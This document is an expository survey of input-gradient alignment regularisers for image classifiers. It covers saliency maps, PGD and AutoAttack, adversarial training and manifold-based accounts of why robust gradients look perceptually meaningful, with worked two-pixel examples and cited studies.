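# Input-Gradient Alignment Regularisers and How Their Saliency Maps Hold Up Under Attack

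## Input gradients, saliency maps and adversarial attacks

An input-gradient alignment regulariser is an extra term in an image classifier's training loss. It lowers the loss when the classifier's input gradient, the derivative of its output with respect to each pixel, resembles the image or points toward a class. Researchers use it in the hope of producing saliency maps, or pictures of this gradient, that people can read and attackers cannot easily alter. Many also hope to make the classifier's predictions harder to fool. A classifier can meet one of these goals and fail another.

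The classifiers are neural networks. Each is a stack of layers that multiply and add their inputs using values called weights. Training tunes these weights on labelled images.

### From class scores to a saliency map

To the network an image $x$ is a long list of colour values. From it the network computes one raw score for every class it knows. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

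$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the predicted class but pushes its probability closer to 1, which interferes with some of the attacks described below. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is large when this probability is small.

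Two different input gradients follow from this. The logit gradient $\nabla_x z_k$ is the input gradient of one class's raw score, taken before the softmax. The loss gradient is the input gradient of the training loss, and it depends on the scores of all the classes at once. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as a weighted sum of logit gradients:

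$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, so the correct class has a negative weight and each wrong class has a weight equal to its probability.

A toy classifier has two classes, A and B, and its input is an image of two grey pixels, with brightness $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.4$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Its logits are $z_A = 3x_1 + x_2 = 2.8$ and $z_B = x_1 + 2x_2 = 1.6$, so the softmax gives A a probability of about 77%. The gradient of A's logit is (3, 1). Drawing its absolute values as brightness gives a saliency map, a picture that scores each pixel's importance to a prediction. In this map, the first pixel is three times as bright as the second.

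A derivative can be read as a pixel's importance because a small change to the pixel moves the score by roughly the derivative times the change, as Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) keep the largest absolute value of the three in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*.

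Now suppose that A is the correct class. The loss gradient is then about (−0.46, 0.23). The second component is positive, so brightening the second pixel raises the loss. This happens because brightening it raises B's score twice as fast as A's. A map of the loss gradient and a map of the logit gradient can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same pixel, and it matters which of them a regulariser acts on.

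The toy classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image and no change to the image can alter its saliency map. Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradient changes with the image. The rate of this change is called the curvature, and the matrix of second derivatives describes it. Where curvature is high, a slight change to the image can produce a very different map.

A plain gradient has another weakness, which is that it only describes the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit at all, although moving it from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the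 gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For class A in the two-pixel image, the scores are 2.4 and 0.4, which add up to the logit of 2.8. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum. The method's inventors estimate that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

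### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers define "small" by choosing a way to measure the size of $\delta$ and limiting that size to a budget $\varepsilon$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

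The two budgets allow quite different attacks. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used as a standard test, Croce and Hein set an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 3, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every value in the picture, but each by no more than four of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The L2 budget lets an attacker change nine values all the way from 0 to 1 if the rest stay the same, or change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by about two steps each.

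The two-pixel case shows why such slight changes can work. Class A leads class B by $2x_1 - x_2$, which is 1.2. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ darkens the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and brightens the second by $\varepsilon$, which shrinks the lead by $3\varepsilon$. Reaching a tie therefore takes a budget of 0.4, an easily visible change. But the lead shrinks by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, and in a real photograph that sum has 150,528 terms, so a much smaller $\varepsilon$ can be enough.

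For a network that bends, the best direction changes along the way, so the attacker moves in small steps. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on defences:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the loss gradient at the current image and moves every colour value by a step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back inside the budget, by clipping each value under an L-infinity budget or by shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is $\varepsilon$ under an L2 budget. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and may run the search several times. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker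 attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack at the end of 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. For each batch of images the trainer first runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

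$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. The gain is large, and it costs some accuracy on clean images. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' 2024 experiments on ImageNet, a normally trained Swin Transformer (a modern vision network) classified 84% of clean images correctly and none at all under attack at 4/255. Adversarial training brought those figures to 77% and 56%. The exchange has not gone away since: Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 4.8% to 54.3% and cut clean accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%.

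Figures like these are only as reliable as the attack used to produce them, because an attack can fail either when the network is robust or when the search is poor. Gradient masking is when a defence looks strong because it misleads gradient-based attacks, but then fails against better ones. Very large logits are enough to cause it. If $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every weight in the loss-gradient formula above becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

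Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

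One of their test cases shows what the combination is for. It was a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained, and its loss gradient vanished in almost every entry. Under the cross-entropy version of PGD it kept an accuracy of 79.67%. Square Attack brought that down to 47.99%, and the other two reached 41.16% and 40.73%. The combined figure was 40.22%, lower than any single attack managed, because the attacks succeeded on different images. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so the masking had not deceived them.)

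Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a set of several attacks, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Attacks outside the set might still succeed, so AutoAttack's figure is an upper limit on true robustness. It is still much more reliable than the figure from plain PGD, and a claim of robustness based on PGD alone deserves some suspicion.

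An attacker can try to change the predicted class, as in all the attacks above, or change the saliency map while keeping the class the same. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that the second kind of attack is still a problem for gradient-based maps.

### Training on a gradient

A regulariser that acts on the input gradient puts a derivative inside the training loss. In general form the loss becomes

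$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda\,R\big(\nabla_x z_y,\, x\big)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on the gradient and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training works by differentiating the loss with respect to the network's weights. To do that here, the computer has to work out how the input gradient itself would change if each weight changed, which means differentiating a second time. The procedure is called double backpropagation. The computer runs the network forwards, runs backwards to get the input gradient, evaluates the penalty, and then differentiates back through both of those runs.

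Penalising an input gradient adds computation to training. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) counts the heavy linear operations for a network of $L$ layers as $2L-1$ in ordinary training and up to $5L-2$ with the penalty, or 99 and up to 248 for 50 layers. Measurements agree well with the count. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put ordinary training at two passes through the network per batch, training with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at five, and adversarial training with three PGD steps at eight. On their hardware, these took 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds respectively. A gradient penalty therefore takes more computation than ordinary training but less than adversarial training with even a short search, which is a good part of its appeal.

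The other difficulty is the activation function, the nonlinearity that a network applies between its linear layers. For years the usual choice was ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the origin, where it does not exist.

In a network with a single unit, $z = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $vw$ while the unit is on. A penalty on this gradient can still adjust the weights because the gradient depends on them, and Etmann shows that the same is true of full ReLU networks. But the gradient doesn't depend on $x$ while the unit is on, so it stays constant as the image changes. It jumps to zero when the unit switches off, and training receives no signal about how near that jump is.

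Anyone trying to alter a saliency map by following gradients is worse off, because the derivative of a logit-gradient map with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere. The standard way round this, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), is to swap ReLU for a smooth stand-in during the search and test the finished image on the original network. The stand-in is softplus:

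$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ brings softplus closer to ReLU but confines its usable second derivative to a narrower band around zero, so the choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. For a similar adjustable curve based on GELU, another smooth activation, the band extends only about $1/\beta$ either side of zero (*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, 2024). In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Singh, Kumari and colleagues also replace ReLU with softplus during training, with $\beta = 50$, but only to compute the alignment penalty. The classification loss still uses ReLU.

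How much smoothness matters in practice was unclear until Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in 2024. They copied a pre-trained ResNet-50, replaced ReLU with GELU in the copy, and briefly retrained both networks. Then they trained each on ImageNet with the same penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The ReLU version reached only 16.94% accuracy on clean images and 6.82% under AutoAttack, while the GELU version reached 60.34% and 30.00%. With adversarial training, which needs no second differentiation, the two activations finished about one point apart under attack, at 31.60% and 32.64%. ReLU networks can therefore become robust, and the problem is training through the gradient. Older gradient penalties that failed on ReLU networks may have failed for this reason. Modern vision transformers, which mostly use smooth activations already, are a fairer test of the idea.

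## What an aligned gradient is, and why robust classifiers have one

Unlike a penalty on the size of the input gradient, an alignment regulariser constrains the gradient's direction, so it needs a target for the gradient to match. Researchers have used the image itself, the image's edges, a direction that leads toward a class, and the set of realistic images. Matching any of these targets is called alignment, but a gradient can match one well and another badly.

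### Matching the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the alignment of a classifier at an image $x$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla_x z(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z(x)\|}$$

where $z$ is the logit of the predicted class. The division removes the scale of the gradient but keeps that of the image, so $\alpha$ is a length between 0 and $\|x\|$. Cosine similarity divides by the image's length as well, and keeps the sign:

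$$\cos(x, \nabla_x z) = \frac{x \cdot \nabla_x z}{\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x z\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image, 0 when the two are perpendicular, and −1 when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image's negative. Because $\alpha$ takes an absolute value, a perfect negative scores as highly as a perfect copy.

For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, $\alpha$ is the distance from the image to that boundary. Take the score $3x_1 + 4x_2$, with one class for positive scores and another for negative ones. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The image (4, 3), in arbitrary units of brightness, has a score of 24, so $\alpha$ is 24/5 = 4.8. The image (5, 0) has a score of 15, so $\alpha$ is 3. An attacker with an L2 budget does best to move straight against the gradient, which lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance and reaches the boundary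 after 4.8 units for the first image and 3 for the second. Both images have length 5, so the first is safer only because it is more closely aligned with the gradient, with a cosine of 0.96 against 0.6.

In this setting alignment and robustness are the same quantity, which is why people hope to use one to get the other. But most classifiers add a constant, called a bias, to their scores. If the score is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, the image (4, 3) scores 14 and lies only 2.8 from the boundary. The bias doesn't change the gradient, so $\alpha$ is still 4.8. Etmann and colleagues show that the distance can be at most $\alpha$ plus the size of the bias divided by the gradient's length. Here that limit is 6.8, which is too far above the actual distance to be much help.

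With several classes, the distance to the boundary depends on the top logit's lead over its nearest rival, not on the top logit alone. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section has logits $3x_1 + x_2$ for class A and $x_1 + 2x_2$ for class B. At the image (0.8, 0.4), the gradient of A's logit has a cosine of 0.99 with the image. The gradient of A's lead over B is (2, −1), and its cosine with the image is 0.6. A saliency map normally shows the first gradient, but the second determines how much an attacker must change the image to change the prediction. Etmann and colleagues therefore also define a "binarised" alignment, which uses the lead instead of the logit.

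### ReLU networks without biases

Much of this carries over from linear classifiers to ReLU networks, as long as they have no biases. Doubling the brightness of the image doubles the output of the first layer, since the layer only multiplies and adds. ReLU passes the doubling on, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, and so does every later layer. In general, $z_k(ax) = a\,z_k(x)$ for any positive $a$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives $x \cdot \nabla_x z_k(ax) = z_k(x)$, and setting $a = 1$ gives

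$$x \cdot \nabla_x z_k(x) = z_k(x)$$

The inner product of the image with a class's logit gradient is therefore the logit itself. Dividing by the two lengths turns this into a formula for the cosine:

$$\cos(x, \nabla_x z_k) = \frac{z_k(x)}{\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|}$$

In such a network, the image alignment for a given image depends only on the ratio of the logit to the length of its gradient. Training can raise the cosine only by increasing that ratio, either by growing the logit proportionally more than the gradient or by shrinking the gradient proportionally more than the logit. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the cosine unchanged because it also makes the gradient ten times longer.

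The same identity holds for the lead over a rival, so binarised alignment equals the lead divided by the length of its gradient. This is the distance to the boundary if the network is linear all the way there. Real networks usually stop being linear before the boundary, but the estimate can still be good. On both ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Etmann and colleagues found that it correlated closely with the distances a strong attack needed to cross the boundary.

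For the loss gradient the sign changes. Combining the identity with the formula for the loss gradient in the previous section gives

$$x \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the prediction is correct, $z_y$ is the largest logit and the result is zero or negative. The cosine between a correctly classified image and its loss gradient is therefore also zero or negative, and a regulariser that rewards a positive cosine would work against the classifier.

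Biases add a remainder to the identity. Etmann and colleagues prove that

$$z_k(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x z_k(x) + b \cdot \nabla_b z_k(x)$$

where $b$ lists all the biases in the network. A single unit $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 1)$ at $x = 3$ has an output of 7, of which 6 comes from the first term and 1 from the second. The averages that batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a network's internal values) stores count as biases too, so few practical ReLU networks are free of them.

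### The same model on a different pixel scale

Suppose a classifier's score is $x_1 + x_2$, with pixels from 0 to 1. Its gradient is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the image (0.9, 0.1). Now suppose we rescale the pixels to run from −1 to 1, using $u = 2x - 1$. The image becomes (0.8, −0.8). To give the same outputs as before, the classifier has to compute $\tfrac12 u_1 + \tfrac12 u_2 + 1$, so its gradient is (½, ½) and the cosine between the gradient and the image is 0.

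The model gives every picture the same score as before, and its saliency map looks the same once scaled for display. The score of 1, which came entirely from the inner product, now comes entirely from the bias.

Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the colour space, shifts and normalisation of the images, but this dependence affects training more than they suggest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a gradient that matches the image is zero at black pixels, whereas if they run from −1 to 1, it is strongly negative at black pixels and zero at mid-grey ones. Laboratories that use the same regulariser with different pixel scales are therefore training toward different gradients, and a reported cosine means little without the scale.

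### Edges, class directions and realistic images

Edges avoid the problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues filter the image to find how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, then square the two results and add them:

$$e(x) = |g_h * x|^2 + |g_v * x|^2$$

Here $g_h$ and $g_v$ are the filters and $*$ means sliding a filter across the image. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves $e(x)$ unchanged, and doubling the contrast multiplies it by four everywhere, so neither changes its cosine with a given vector. Edge alignment is the cosine between this map and a logit gradient. It is a narrower form of image alignment, because a perfectly edge-aligned gradient is zero inside large, evenly bright areas, which have no edges. Since $e(x)$ is never negative, a perfect score also requires that brightening any edge pixel raises the logit.

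Class-direction alignment has a different target for each class. It is the cosine between a class's logit gradient and a direction that makes the image look more like that class, such as the difference between a typical image of the class and the current image. Suppose a typical image of class B in the two-pixel example is (0.2, 0.9). The direction toward it from (0.8, 0.4) is (−0.6, 0.5), which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. The gradient of B's logit is (1, 2). Its cosine with the image is 0.8, but its cosine with this direction is only 0.23, because brightening the first pixel raises B's score but makes the image look less like B. Changing the pixel scale doesn't affect this measure, because a shift cancels out when one image is subtracted from another.

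The last target is a whole set of directions. Most grids of pixels look like static, and natural images are thought to lie near a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible grids, known as the data manifold. At any image on it, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look realistic. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure a map by the share of its length that lies in this space:

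$$\frac{\|P_x \nabla_x z\|}{\|\nabla_x z\|}$$

where $P_x$ projects onto the tangent space. The result runs from 0 to 1, but a random vector does not score 0. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the image has $d$ pixel values, a random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For one set of 32-by-32 digits, which Bordt and colleagues generated so that they would know its manifold exactly, $k$ is 10 and $d$ is 1,024, giving a baseline of about 0.1. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the baseline to 0.012 and lowered the scores of real gradients too. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

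When Bordt and colleagues split maps of the digits into two parts, the part inside the tangent space showed strokes and shapes, and the rest looked like scattered spots. Participants in a user study, who knew nothing about the theory, also judged the tangent part to be more structured. However, even a random vector looks structured once projected onto the tangent space, so a high score makes a map look sensible but doesn't show that the map explains the prediction.

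### What robust classifiers' gradients look like

Aligned gradients were at first an unintended result of adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks and noticed that those of the robust networks were much closer to what people see in the images. They called this an unexpected benefit and reasoned that, because people do not notice small perturbations, a network that has learned to ignore them should depend on features more like the ones people use.

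Their theoretical example shows how this could change a gradient. One feature of the data agrees with the label 95% of the time. The others are almost pure noise, each shifted slightly toward the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, with a shift of 0.03 and noise of standard deviation 1. Their average has the same shift but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a linear classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can reverse every shift, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first feature instead and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the ordinary classifier's saliency map is spread thinly over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's map is concentrated on one.

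The example also explains the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this data, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19% against such an attacker. Real images may not divide into one strong feature and many weak ones.

Randomised smoothing can produce the same effect as adversarial training, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) showed in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* This defence adds random noise to an image many times and averages the network's outputs, so that the prediction provably stays the same within a certain L2 distance of the image. They took a smoothed ImageNet network and changed photographs step by step to raise the logit of another class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. They allowed a total L2 change of up to 40, about 13 times the usual test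 budget of 3. The photographs took on recognisable features of the target class, as they also did with an adversarially trained network, whereas with an ordinary network they only became grainier.

More noise in the smoothing made the images more coherent. At low noise, the procedure scattered features of the class around the image, while at high noise it tended to produce a single object. The images that Kaur and colleagues generated from blurry random starting points also resembled their classes but were often incoherent. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

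Kaur and colleagues use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for this drawing ability, which is close to class-direction alignment. Others use the term for maps that resemble the image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) lists both uses and a third, for the sharper maps that come from averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. Researchers usually judge all three by eye.

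Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely saliency maps follow edges by correlating the logarithms of saliency maps and edge maps on 10,000 ImageNet images. The average correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and +0.56 for both an adversarially trained one and a third network trained with a penalty on gradient size. The ordinary network's map is brightest in flat areas of the picture, while the robust networks' maps are brightest along outlines. The researchers suspect that the true relationship is stronger, because the edge map also includes the outlines of irrelevant objects. Robust gradients are also far smaller. In the same study, the absolute values of the loss gradient added up to 3,892 on average for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Rescaling a saliency map for display hides this difference.

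The evidence for alignment with the image itself is weaker. Etmann and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing penalties on gradient size and found that the median of $\alpha$ rose with the median distance to the boundary on both ImageNet and MNIST, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Within a single network, images with higher alignment were further from the boundary on MNIST, but there was no visible relationship on ImageNet.

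The signs of the inner products weaken the ImageNet result further. Before the absolute value was taken, the median inner product was close to zero, so for about half of the images the robust gradient was closer to the image's negative than to the image itself. The rise in $\alpha$ came from a wider spread of values in both directions.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how close the networks were to linear. In their upper bound on the distance to the boundary, the alignment term made up less than 55% of the bound for the least robust ImageNet network and almost 85% for the most robust. The penalty may therefore have made the networks simpler as well as more robust, bringing them closer to the linear case, in which alignment and distance to the boundary agree.

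They ended by suggesting, but not testing, a regulariser that would raise alignment directly:

$$\lambda\big(\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla_x z\|^2 - (x \cdot \nabla_x z)^2\big)$$

This is zero when the image and gradient are parallel and positive otherwise. For the gradient (3, 4) and the image (4, 3), it is 49, leaving out $\lambda$. Halving the gradient reduces it to 12.25 without changing the gradient's direction. The authors pointed out that any robustness gained this way might therefore come from the gradient's smaller size rather than its direction.

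### On and off the manifold

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposed an early explanation, that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the image manifold. An attacker who follows the gradient then arrives at something closer to a real picture, so the gradient looks meaningful because it is the difference between the two pictures. Bordt and colleagues later found that L2 adversarial training raised the share of the gradient tangent to the manifold on all of their datasets. Under ordinary training, high accuracy did not raise this share, which fell as the network fitted its labels more closely.

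Srinivas and colleagues formalised this idea. They call a model off-manifold robust if random noise perpendicular to the manifold changes its output much less than random noise in general does, and they prove that for very small noise this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the manifold. An example with two pixels shows how the proof works. Suppose the two pixels are equally bright in every realistic image, so the manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$. A gradient of (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) along the line and (1, −1) across it. Small noise $u$ changes the output by the inner product of the gradient with $u$, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the part of the gradient that lies in the noise's directions. This squared length is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ for noise in all directions and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for noise only across the line. Their ratio, 0.2, is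 both a measure of the model's sensitivity off the manifold and the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold.

Since the two properties are the same thing, neither explains the other. The explanation has to come from training. In their main argument, Srinivas and colleagues split a penalty on the squared length of the gradient into a penalty on the part along the manifold and one on the part across it. The classifier needs a slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part lowers accuracy. All the training images lie on the manifold, so the slope across it doesn't help classification and can shrink without lowering accuracy. In the two-pixel case, the penalty can remove (1, −1) and leave (2, 2) without changing the score of any realistic image. Without the penalty, nothing in the training loss pushes the part across the manifold toward zero.

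This explains why a robust gradient looks like part of a natural image, but not why it would favour the object over the background, since a changed background is realistic too. For that, Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels that carries all the information about the class, and a distractor, whose distribution is the same for every class. They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one, which knows exactly how probable each image is within each class. When the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class $y$ is

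$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

If signal and distractor vary independently within each class, the distractor contributes the same amount to $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$ for every $j$. Because the weights $p(j \mid x)$ add up to 1, the subtraction removes that contribution completely. The gradient is therefore zero on the background and lies on what the paper calls the signal manifold. The paper hypothesises that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie there.

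To test the theory, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much noise along and across the manifold changed the outputs. All three methods went through the same stages:

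| Regime | Sensitivity across the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, at first higher than along it | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still high | Most image-like |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Less image-like again |

A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, can be used to calculate the direction in which an image becomes more probable. One study judged how image-like a gradient was by comparing it with this direction, using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that tends to agree with human judgement. Similarity peaked at an intermediate strength of every method on CIFAR-10, and of adversarial training on a small-image version of ImageNet. More robustness therefore does not always mean better-aligned gradients.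 Past the peak, the network stops responding to changes that actually alter the class.

These experiments support the claim about the manifold better than the claim about the signal. The diffusion model's direction covers the whole picture, including the background, where the theory predicts that an ideal classifier's gradient vanishes. Only one experiment separated the two claims, using digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, though the ordinary network showed a milder form of this. The authors also concede that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor, because backgrounds are themselves evidence of the class, so a robust gradient that highlights the background on ImageNet could be correct.

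*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) offers their account as a possible reason why robust models leak more about their training images: if the models' gradients point in meaningful directions, an attacker who follows them gets a better reconstruction.

### What the attack norm does to the map

The effect of robust training also depends on the type of perturbation, which the account above leaves out. L-infinity attacks, as in the earlier two-pixel case, lower a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values). L2 attacks lower it by $\varepsilon$ times their L2 norm, or ordinary length. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) extends this pairing to a general duality between the norm that limits the attack and the norm that training penalises on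 the gradient.

Minimising the two norms gives different maps. Suppose that typical images of two classes differ by (2, 1), and that a linear classifier has to give them scores 2 apart. The weights with the smallest L1 norm are (1, 0), which use only the more informative pixel. The weights with the smallest L2 norm are (0.8, 0.4), which point exactly along the difference between the classes. So in this example, training against L2 attacks gives perfect class-direction alignment, and training against L-infinity attacks gives a sparser map with a cosine of 0.89.

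Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. They study a training method closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the width of the network grow and the attack budget shrinks at a suitable rate, this method selects, among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises a combination of the average gradient norm and the network's complexity. For L-infinity attacks the gradient norm is L1, which favours gradients with many zeros. The proof covers binary classification, and the method matches standard adversarial training exactly only for certain losses.

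Their experiments go further than the proof. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adversarial training with even a small L-infinity budget, which barely affected clean accuracy, lowered the L1 norm of the gradient and pushed more of its entries below fixed thresholds. Pre-trained ImageNet networks showed the same trend. A fixed threshold exaggerates the effect, since shrinking the whole gradient pushes entries below it without changing the map's pattern. But Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale, also rose, though not under L2 adversarial training. A robust classifier's saliency map therefore looks clean partly because of the attack chosen for training, and a sparse map is not necessarily aligned.

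### How far from real images the alignment reaches

Everything so far concerns gradients at or near real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the rest of the space. They started from pure random noise, followed the gradient until a network was at least 90% confident of some class, and repeated this many times to map out the region that the network assigns to the class. Then they estimated how many dimensions the region fills, using the participation ratio:

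$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the collected images along their principal directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio is about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, but it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network accepted as members of a class. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts vastly more images as cats than a person would. This mismatch has been called exponential misalignment. Such a large region passes close to almost every image, which would explain why an attacker needs such a small change. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones.

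The collected images are a harder test of perceptual alignment than photographs altered by gradient steps. A network with 43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 produced no recognisable images for any class. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its ratios were lowest (between 80 and 140). For most other classes, its images looked like noise.

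The method itself is biased because every search begins from noise. If the region is close by, the search ends while the image is still mostly noise, and the ratio comes out high. The ratio therefore measures how soon the search ends as much as the region's shape. The correlation with robustness also doesn't show which causes which.

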